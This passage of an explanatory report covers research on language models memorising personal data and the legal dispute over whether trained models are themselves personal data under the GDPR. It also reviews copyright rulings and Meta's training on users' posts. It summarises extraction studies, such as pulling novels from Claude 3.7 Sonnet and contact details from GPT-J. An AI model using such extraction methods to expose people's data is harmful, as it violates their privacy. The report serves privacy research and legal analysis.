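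Tests that count only exact copies miss some of the text a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives examples from novels. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five edits was 86%. This matters for personal data because a sentence about someone's illness usually still reveals the illness after one word has changed.

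### How much a model can hold

A model is much smaller than its corpus, which limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They define a model as containing information about a passage if the passage can be described more briefly with the model than without it. They then subtract whatever a good general model of the language would also have predicted, and call the remaining information about that particular passage unintended memorisation.

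To find the maximum amount a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for its own family of models. Capacity evidently depends on the model's design, its training and the kind of data.

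A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like one of Meta's Llama 3 models, can hold about 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 0.002 bits per training token, far too little to store the whole corpus. But seven random digits take up only about 23 bits, so the model could hold more than a billion telephone numbers if it stored nothing else, or about 275 million at 0.8 bits per parameter. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised a particular person's data.

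Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Models given more data retained less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. The researchers predict that most modern models were trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably, from the model alone, whether an average passage was in the corpus. This gives people some protection but makes it harder for them to prove that a company used their posts.

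Models can memorise famous books far more thoroughly than the average text. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed almost all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from Llama 3 70B (70 billion parameters) after supplying only the first 500 tokens. They could extract more from popular books, which probably occur more often in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers had estimated for the worst case.

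Commercial chatbots have memorised books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting nearly complete copies of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had less success with three other companies' services under the conditions they tested, but warn that this does not show that Claude memorises more in general. The web has many full or partial copies of these novels, fewer of a politician's much-copied biography, and very few of a private person's forum post.

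### Planted biographies

With ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding their own texts to the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. In some of the corpora, they inserted court cases, chats and biographies generated from a template, with details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. They randomly chose how often each text would occur, up to 256 times, and left some texts out for comparison.

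The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could identify a missing detail in a biography with almost 100% accuracy once it had trained on 16 copies. In that test, the model saw the rest of the biography and chose from several candidate answers. Accuracy was much lower when Wei and colleagues supplied only the person's name. Some details were also easier to recover than others, so a model may retain someone's occupation but not their email address from the same page.

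With the same number of copies of the planted texts, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The finished model had forgotten texts that occurred only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual of those that occurred only in the last quarter. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using large corpora and placing sensitive data early in training. However, a developer can place sensitive data early only if it knows which data are sensitive, and in that case it could often leave them out.

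In another experiment, the researchers replaced the exact copies with differently worded versions of each biography. The 8-billion-parameter model could still supply the details. When each biography was repeated many times, it did this from a name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. Deduplication may therefore not help someone whose story ten newspapers have each told in their own words.

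### Removing one person's data can expose another's

The obvious remedy for memorised personal data is to delete it from the corpus and train the model again. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the people whose data remains. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each of them once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts from ordinary web pages and collected the email addresses it produced.

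Borkar and colleagues deleted those addresses from the dataset and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again. The same prompts then produced other people's addresses. They repeated the procedure, and new addresses stopped appearing only after the fourth round. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Variation between training runs does not fully explain these results, because five models retrained on the full dataset produced fewer new addresses than the models retrained after a deletion.

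The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a higher probability than addresses that were never extracted, but it produced other addresses instead. When a company grants one person's erasure request, it may therefore increase the risk of exposure for someone who made no request. The company should test the new model for everyone's data, not only the data it deleted, though this risk is hardly a reason to refuse the request.

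Adding data also increased the exposure of people whose data were already there. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. They extracted 57 addresses from the model fine-tuned on half of them and 283 from the model fine-tuned on all of them. The first 10% of the addresses were in every dataset, but the model fine-tuned on all the addresses revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of that 10% as the model fine-tuned on them alone.

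A model can reveal an address later in training that it did not reveal earlier. In some experiments, up to a third of the memorised addresses surfaced this way. The usual cause was new text with similar names, so training on one John's address could lead the model to reveal another's. When researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, all but 10 of the 177 addresses they examined stayed hidden. A company that tests its model and then fine-tunes it on customers' emails would therefore have to test it again, for the old data as well as the new.

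These experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning on small datasets. Nobody has shown how large the effect is when a company removes a few thousand people's data from a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Do models remember personal details or guess them?

Two papers from early 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about real contact details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) checked 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile by hand, and gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each one. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the telephone numbers.

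Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such results mostly reflect guessing. If the prompt contains the name Maria Jansen, a model can produce maria.jansen@gmail.com without ever having seen that address. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the telephone numbers. On average, the prompt contained 90% of the answer for the email addresses it completed and 50% for those it did not. Some of the completed telephone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

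When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that revealed at least half the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero. The models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data if the prompt contained strong enough clues. This is good evidence that some of the reported leaks were guesses, and it casts doubt on the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found, since they did not exclude such clues.

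Luo and colleagues may have undercounted the contact details that models memorise. For exact matches, they counted only the model's most probable answer, which Hayes and colleagues showed can miss most of what is extractable. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was trained on the Pile. Researchers prompted it 5,000 times without giving it any name or address, and on average its answers contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. Guessing from clues cannot easily explain this result. The model probably retained so many addresses because they recur throughout those emails. Most likely, models memorise contact details that recur in the training data and guess many of the others.

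A model may retain much more about someone than contact details. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on facts such as a person's occupation, birthplace and citizenship. The facts were about 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata, a public database. A model passed if it scored the true fact higher than 100 false alternatives, after a correction for what it would have guessed from a similar name.

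For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The rate for well-known people rose above 80% when Staufer counted a fact as memorised if the model passed with any one of several wordings of the question. He suggests that this looser count may be enough for the GDPR, under which it matters whether someone could reasonably obtain the data. Even his lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the test gives little evidence about somebody like tuinfluiter58.

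### Memorised, inferred or invented

When a chatbot states that someone has Parkinson's disease, it may have memorised this from a web page, inferred it (for instance, from the person's questions about grip and medication), or made it up. The answer can look identical in all three cases. Morris and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any text, so the output alone does not prove memorisation.

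Language models can infer personal details that nobody wrote down. Staufer cites experiments by Staab and colleagues (2023) in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The model needs only the posts and general knowledge of how people write. Lermen and colleagues identified Hacker News users in a similar way, with the help of web search. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks when models combine the traces people leave online.

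The *Hubble* experiments include a case between memorising and inferring. Wei and colleagues planted chats in the training corpus under random usernames, in which the speakers revealed their habits and interests without listing them. They then gave the model a description of a person and ten usernames to choose from. In the best case, with chats that occurred 64 times in the corpus, the model picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave it the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance.

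Details that a model invents are easy to mistake for leaked personal data. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" almost always produces something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. A test that counts everything with an @ sign as a leak will therefore overstate how much the model has memorised. The false murder story about the Norwegian man combined invented claims with correct details about his children and home town, which shows that parts of the same answer can have different origins.

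Deleting a page from the training data helps only against memorisation. A model can still infer an illness from what a user types, or falsely state that someone committed a crime.

### What secret corpora hide

Most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a model's output appeared in it. To test ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of public web text as a substitute. If ChatGPT produced a long, unusual passage that also appeared in this text, they could be fairly sure that the model had memorised it. Passages they did not find there might still have been memorised from OpenAI's own data, so their figures for memorisation are minimums.

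Researchers depend on models with public training corpora, such as Pythia and Hubble, for more exact results, but these models are small and were trained on far less text than commercial models. Extrapolating from them is hard because larger models memorise more, while larger corpora leave less capacity to memorise each passage, and the balance may differ between companies. The commercial models in these experiments also date from 2025 or earlier.

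*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that may help auditors who have a sample of the suspected training data. It uses identifiers that already occur in web text, and auditors can create new ones afterwards for comparison. If the model responds differently to the old identifiers than to the new ones, the sample was probably in the corpus. The auditor does not need to retrain the model or have data that the company set aside in advance. But there is still no reliable way to find out whether a single forum post was in the training data.

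A developer can search its own training data and calculate the probability that its model will produce any passage in it. Many developers publish extraction rates when they release a model, but according to Hayes and colleagues these usually come from the one-attempt test. An outsider who fails to extract a telephone number cannot tell whether the model never retained it, the prompt was wrong or a thousand more attempts would have been enough. The company that trained a commercial model therefore holds most of the evidence about what the model has memorised.

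## Whether a trained model is itself personal data: the dispute since 2024

Regulators agree that a training corpus taken from the web contains personal data, and that a chatbot's answers sometimes do. They disagree about whether the model itself does, as a large file of numbers that a company can copy, sell or publish. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that such a file contains no personal data. Five months later, the EDPB concluded that it can, and that a developer who claims its model contains none has to demonstrate this.

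### Hamburg's argument, from tokens to rights

In a *Discussion Paper* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection first distinguished the language model from the AI system around it. A chatbot also includes a user interface, input and output filters, and often a database or web search. Personal data may pass through any of these, but the Commissioner asked only whether the model itself stores any.

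Before training, software cuts each text into tokens from a fixed list, usually several tens of thousands long, and replaces each token with a number. The Commissioner's example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). It starts with the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The token "ogen", near its end, also occurs in *personenbezogen*, the German for "personal" in "personal data". The model therefore has no entry for Mia Müller, only fragments that it also uses for other words.

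Training then adjusts the parameters, which capture how the tokens relate to each other. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" becomes more probable than "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). In the Commissioner's view, this is a fact about German, not about anyone called Müller. Training reduces individual texts to such patterns, and the model generates each answer anew. The Commissioner also rejected a comparison with encryption, because the right key restores the whole of an encrypted file, but no key can restore a corpus from a model.

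The Commissioner argues from this description that tokens and the relations between them do not "relate to" a person under Article 4(1), because they do not point to anyone. In the CJEU's cases, by contrast, an IP address, an exam script or a vehicle identification number pointed to a particular person or to something that person owned. If the Commissioner is right, it makes no difference who holds the model or what means of identification they have, because information that relates to nobody is not personal data on either the objective or the relative view.

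The Commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that this made the models themselves personal data. Some output matches the training data only by coincidence. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Extracting real training data typically takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and, to confirm the results, a copy of the training data. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on extracting text from ChatGPT covered only the queries, not their time and skill or the comparison with nine terabytes of web text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law.

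The Commissioner concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, although training one on such data is. If a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person's rights to access, correction and sometimes erasure cover the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model. An organisation may use a model that another company trained unlawfully, because only the developer is responsible for the violation. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of models in October 2023, comparing them to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

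### The EDPB's test and the evidence it expects

In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that such a model can itself be personal data. Information from the corpus may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The test is whether someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used.

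Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to supply data about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to imitate it. For all other models, the authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
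- the likelihood that someone obtains the data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The authority must consider the means available to the developer and to other people, including anyone who gets hold of the model without permission. It may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. A filter on a chatbot's answers can make it harder to extract personal data through queries, but it does not protect against someone who has the parameters and can run the model without the filter.

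A company that claims its model is anonymous should ideally be able to produce:

- its data protection impact assessment, or its reasons for not making one, and any advice from its data protection officer;
- the sources of its training data, including web addresses, and what it did to limit the personal data in each;
- the measures it took during training, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model;
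- the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of how this affects the model;
- measurements of the likelihood of re-identification, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results;
- what it told the organisations using the model about the remaining risks.

The tests should cover known attacks, such as making a model repeat its training data or working out whether a particular record was in that data. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the documents do not convince an authority that the company took effective measures, the authority can find that the company breached the accountability principle. The Garante had based its finding about OpenAI's legal ground on the same principle. The opinion guides the authorities, which must take the utmost account of it, but it does not decide whether any particular model is anonymous.

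Other German regulators have departed from Hamburg's reasoning. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg noted that people may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. California's legislature has gone further by listing AI systems among the formats in which personal information can exist.

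### Which premises survive the experiments

Hamburg's argument about tokens would also exclude ordinary text files from the definition of personal data. A word processor stores a letter about Mia Müller as numbers, none of which relates to her on its own, yet nobody doubts that the letter is personal data. The Commissioner could reply that the computer restores the letter exactly, whereas training discards the references to individuals. This is true for most of a corpus, since a model is far too small to hold it all.

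Some of the passages a model memorises contain information about particular people. If a model has learned to continue "Mia Müller's number is" with the right digits, its parameters contain a fact about her rather than about the German language. No key unlocks the whole corpus, but the opening words of a memorised passage work much like a key to that passage. The Hamburg Commissioner described reproduction as something seen in fine-tuned models, yet Carlini and colleagues had recovered private individuals' contact details from GPT-2 without any fine-tuning.

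The argument about effort is better because it can hold for some models but not others. It requires extraction to be difficult, rare or illegal. All three are doubtful when a developer publishes the parameters, because users then have no safeguards to break, pay no query fees and can make thousands of attempts unnoticed. Checking the results may also be easy, since a neighbour who asks a chatbot about Mia Müller can recognise her address without the training corpus, and the developer already has the corpus. *The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) adds that memorisation happens during training, so a user's attack only reveals what the model already contains.

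*Breyer* is also an awkward authority for this argument. In that case, the Court asked how hard it was to connect an IP address with a name. A sentence extracted from a model may already include the name, so the effort lies in extracting the sentence. Hamburg and the EDPB both apply the *Breyer* test to extraction, which seems sensible, but the CJEU has not said that the test fits there. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?*, a commentary on Hamburg's paper, objects that storage is the wrong question.

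The EDPB's position assumes that personal data someone can obtain from a model were in the model, but Luo and colleagues showed that models can guess an email address from a name. In one passage, the EDPB asks authorities to check that no output relates to anyone in the training data. Read literally, this would make a correct guess or an invented crime count against anonymity, even if the model had retained nothing about the person. Almost any general chatbot would fail, because it will write something about any name a user enters. The EDPB's summary of the test is narrower. It concerns whether someone can obtain the data used in training, which better fits the question of whether the model is itself personal data.

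The test also requires measuring a likelihood for every person in a corpus that may mention hundreds of millions of people. The usual one-attempt test is not enough, because the EDPB expressly includes probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues found can reveal several times as much. The EDPB sets no threshold for "insignificant", and the ratio of training data to parameters is only an average, so it cannot establish the likelihood for any one person. A large model trained on ordinary web text will therefore have trouble passing, but a small one trained on carefully filtered text might pass.

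Models also memorise more about some people than others, whereas the EDPB's test gives one answer for the whole model. A model may be able to recite a politician's biography but contain nothing about tuinfluiter58, the gardener with Parkinson's. The politician's data are enough to mean the model is not anonymous, but they do not make its parameters the gardener's personal data. A request from the gardener might therefore cover the corpus and the chatbot's answers but not the model.

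### What follows for people who download, erase or export a model

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download. If a Dutch housing association downloads such an open-weight model to summarise tenants' letters, data protection law does not, according to the Hamburg Commissioner, apply to storing the file on its server. The association's duties begin when it enters the first letter, and it should take its own precautions against extraction, such as filters.

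If the model is not anonymous, the association processes personal data just by storing it. It decides why and how to use the model, so it is also the controller for that storage. It would need a legal ground for holding information about strangers, and an exception under Article 9 if the information concerns their health. Article 11 and the exception for disproportionate effort would probably excuse it from finding and notifying these people, but neither replaces a legal ground. Somebody who runs the same model at home for purely personal purposes falls outside the GDPR under Article 2(2)(c).

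The association may also have to investigate the developer. The EDPB expects an organisation to assess whether another company's non-anonymous model was trained unlawfully before deploying it. The organisation should consider where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement, and look more closely if its own use carries greater risks. If the model is open-weight and its developer does not disclose the corpus, the association can read a published decision against the developer, but it has no practical way to find out whether the developer trained the model on an illegally copied forum.

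Developers have a strong reason to make their models anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, as long as the operation involves no personal data. The company can still be fined for the training. If the model retains personal data and the same company deploys it, whether the unlawful training also makes the deployment unlawful depends on the case. Hamburg's position would treat every language model as anonymous without requiring proof.

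The answer also determines what a company must do when it grants an erasure request. On Hamburg's view, it can fulfil the request by deleting the data from its inputs and preventing the chatbot from producing them. If the weights contain the person's data, Article 17 also applies to the weights, and filtering the chatbot's output doesn't change the weights. Erasure is much harder once a developer has published the model. Article 19 requires a controller to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that let anonymous users download its model has no list of recipients and cannot make them replace their copies.

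If a model's weights are personal data, Chapter V of the GDPR also restricts their export from the European Economic Area. A European developer may send them to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. To run the model on servers in any other country, or to license it to a customer there, the developer needs safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. An American company that sends a model to Europe does not face the same restriction. The GDPR does not limit the export of an anonymous model.

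### One model in different hands

The relative approach is a possible compromise. *Part 19* (2024), an article on the law firm Vischer's blog, proposes judging whether a model contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write the inputs and can see the outputs. The CJEU confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, which makes it easier to argue the same about a model.

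Suppose a model only rarely produces Mia Müller's telephone number in response to a certain prompt. A chatbot customer whom the provider cuts off after ten attempts will probably never see the number. Somebody with the model's weights can keep trying until it appears. They can also see the probabilities behind each answer, which a chat window does not show, and use a comparison like Staufer's to check whether the model links Müller more strongly to one illness than to others.

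The customer does not hold the model, so their duties cover only the data they enter and receive. The relative approach matters more for those who hold the weights. A developer can compare the weights with its training corpus, while the housing association has only the model and no reason to search it for information about strangers. If the holder's expected use counts, as Stalla-Bourdillon reads *Breyer*, the weights might be anonymous for the association and personal data for an agency that downloads the same file to run background checks.

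The relative approach would relieve many downloaders of responsibility, but few publishers. A developer that releases weights to everyone cannot assume that only housing associations will use them, and Recital 26 requires it to consider the means that other people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. A developer that keeps its weights secret can limit what outsiders do, but it has the corpus and the technical staff to extract data itself. In both cases, most of the responsibility stays with the company that chose the training data.

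### Do models contain copies? Munich and London

Copyright courts have faced a similar question. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a case against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA had argued that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely verbatim in response to simple queries. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's premise that reproduction typically requires an attack. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court held that the models "reproducibly contained" the lyrics and that memorising them was itself a reproduction. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court accepted that training data are hard to remove from a model but still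 required OpenAI to prevent further infringements.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model did not store Getty's works and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty had argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright. It had not argued that the model contained copies (Faegre Drinker, 2025), so the contrast with the Munich ruling is smaller than it looks.

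Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. By then the Munich court had also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, though that judgment was not yet final, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Suno had objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. According to Conventus Law, the court held that a model memorises a work if it takes over at least part of the content, beyond the patterns it would normally learn, even if the copy is not exact. Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

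That appeal could also affect whether developers publish or host their models. Taylor Wessing (2026) note that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought the weights into the United Kingdom, because the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty wins, a developer might avoid liability by offering its model only as an online service.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes, but he and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy. Such a test would resemble the EDPB's, applied separately to each work. But copyright protects the expression of a work, while personal data include the information itself. A model that has learned someone's diagnosis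 from ten differently worded articles may therefore contain personal data without containing a copy of any of the articles.

The CJEU has yet to decide either question. Its press release of 3 November, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes *Like Company v Google* as the first case on generative AI to reach the Court. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's press articles, not personal data. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) recommends that the Court reject the questions about training as inadmissible, because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he nevertheless concludes that training involves reproducing works, which EU copyright law usually permits under its exception for text and data mining. If the judges follow him on admissibility,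 they will not need to decide whether a trained model contains copies.

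## When companies may train on people's posts without consent: 2024 to 2026

Many of the posts a model learns from contain personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for using them, whether or not the trained model contains personal data too. Meta, X and LinkedIn hold years of posts by European users and trained on them without asking for consent. Like OpenAI before them, they relied on legitimate interest. The Italian authority never decided whether this ground justifies training, but since 2024 the CJEU, the EDPB and a German court have each dealt with part of the question.

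### The three conditions

A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR must prove that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data for that purpose, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The Dutch data protection authority used to hold that an interest met the first condition only if the law recognised it, and that simply wanting to make money did not qualify. On that basis, it fined the KNLTB, the national tennis association, €525,000 for selling members' details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The CJEU disagreed in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22) on 4 October 2024, holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to the law.

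The ruling helped the tennis association less than it helped other companies. The Court said the association could have told its members in advance and asked whether they wanted it to share their details. It also told the Dutch court to consider whether members could have expected their club data to reach a gambling company, and what harm might follow.

Two months later the EDPB applied the three conditions to AI in Opinion 28/2024. To meet the first condition, an interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. Most developers will therefore meet this condition, though a company that collects posts in case it can use them to train a future model might not.

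For the second condition, a company has to consider whether it could reach its goal with less personal data or none. If a model trained without personal data would be good enough, using personal data is not necessary. The EDPB looks for an alternative that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes an advocate general's opinion from 2008, under which an alternative only has to perform adequately. For example, a model trained on synthetic posts might write acceptable Dutch but miss current slang. The company could then do without real posts under the advocate general's test, but it could argue that it needs them under the EDPB's own wording.

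The third condition is a balancing test, in which the EDPB considers what people could reasonably expect, how the processing might harm them and what the company does to protect them. People's expectations depend partly on a site's privacy settings and whether they gave their data to the company directly. A paragraph in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users expect their posts to train a model. Possible harms include losing control over one's data and having a model reveal it. People may also censor themselves if they feel that companies are collecting everything they write.

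Safeguards can tip the balance in a company's favour, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests offering an opt-out before training begins, without the conditions attached to the right to object in Article 21. It also suggests waiting between collecting posts and using them, replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, and letting people report personal data that a model has memorised.

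The EDPB did not decide whether any particular company met the conditions. If a company fails to meet them, an authority can fine it and order it to delete the unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft from July 2026, apply the same three conditions to text that developers take from other companies' websites.

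### How Meta's plan changed

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead authority in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. On 10 June it announced the plan to users, with a start date of 26 June. The privacy organisation noyb complained to data protection authorities about Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, a German consumer organisation sent a warning letter, and the DPC also raised concerns. Meta postponed the training that month. According to the lawyers Kelly and O'Shea, the DPC did not have to use its power to go to court.

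After the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 at the DPC's request, Meta submitted a revised plan. The DPC (2025) sought comments from the other European authorities and recommended changes, and on 21 May 2025 it listed what Meta had done in response. Meta had:

- notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, with a longer period in which to act;
- simplified the form for objecting and made it work inside the apps and in every European country;
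- explained how users could switch all their published posts from public to private;
- added measures to remove identifying details from the training data, filter the datasets and filter the model's output;
- updated its legitimate-interest assessment and other risk assessments.

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start using adults' data to train its AI on 27 May. It would use their public posts, comments, profile pictures, photos, videos and reviews, including those from past years, as well as their activity in public groups and their conversations with its AI. The plan excluded private posts and the accounts of under-18s.

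The DPC neither approved nor prohibited the plan. It required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. In *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a comment published by the American think tank ICLE, Mikołaj Barczentewicz took the DPC to have no objection, including to the use of legitimate interest.

Other authorities were less comfortable. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned of serious data protection concerns in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025). The Hamburg Commissioner began an urgent procedure against Meta shortly before the training was due to start. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), he intended to bar Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. The procedure was consistent with his earlier argument that models contain no personal data, because he had always accepted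 that training on personal data is processing.

On 12 May the consumer organisation for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. Two days later noyb announced that it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, according to the legal blog CR-online (2025).

### What the Cologne court decided

The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025 (15 UKl 2/25), four days before the training began. The consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, published the judgment, which is provisional. In urgent proceedings the court only had to find Meta's factual claims more likely true than not, and it could not refer questions to the CJEU.

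The consumer organisation argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary or proportionate, and that the safeguards would not work. It also argued that the training violated the ban on processing special category data. Its application covered only what users had posted, so the court did not rule on their conversations with Meta's AI.

The court readily found that Meta met the first condition. It cited the tennis ruling in accepting that a commercial interest could be legitimate. Meta had described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft text, adapted to regional customs. Meta wanted to start at once, so the interest was not speculative. The Hamburg Commissioner, whom the court heard the day before its decision, agreed that the interest was legitimate.

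On necessity, the consumer organisation proposed training on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with the AI, and argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court replied that if the law allows training on the basis of legitimate interest at all, judges must not set requirements that nobody can meet. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative on the evidence available in urgent proceedings. Scraping the open web would supply less of the regional material Meta wanted and would be more intrusive, since Meta's safeguards would not apply there. The Hamburg Commissioner accepted necessity in principle but had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and number plates. The court thought Meta met this concern by removing identifying details.

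The tennis ruling may make it harder for Meta to argue that training without consent was necessary. If an association could have asked its members, Meta could have asked its users, whom it was already contacting by email and in its apps. The EDPB refers to that passage of the ruling when discussing companies with a direct relationship to the people whose data they use. Meta could answer that asking for consent would be less effective because too few people would respond, and that it was not selling anyone's details to a gambling company. The first answer works only if an alternative has to be equally effective. Under the advocate general's more demanding test, Meta would have to show that a model trained on the posts of those who agreed would not be good enough.

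### Old posts, new posts and posts about others

The court separated three groups of data when weighing users' interests against Meta's. The first was what users had posted about themselves since 26 June 2024. Meta had announced on 10 June that it would use posts from 26 June, so the court found that users had to expect this and that their interests did not outweigh Meta's. The date is open to criticism because Meta soon postponed the plan, and someone who had read both announcements could well have thought their posts were safe. The Hamburg Commissioner preferred 27 May 2025, when the training actually started.

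The second group was users' own older posts. The court found that people could not have expected the training, because for a long time few users knew what AI training was, and Meta itself took measures against scraping. The court refused to let the industry's habit of scraping determine what people should expect. It also found that a general expectation that Meta would improve its products was not enough. The Hamburg Commissioner saw a fundamental difference between improving an existing service and developing a separate model that anyone can use.

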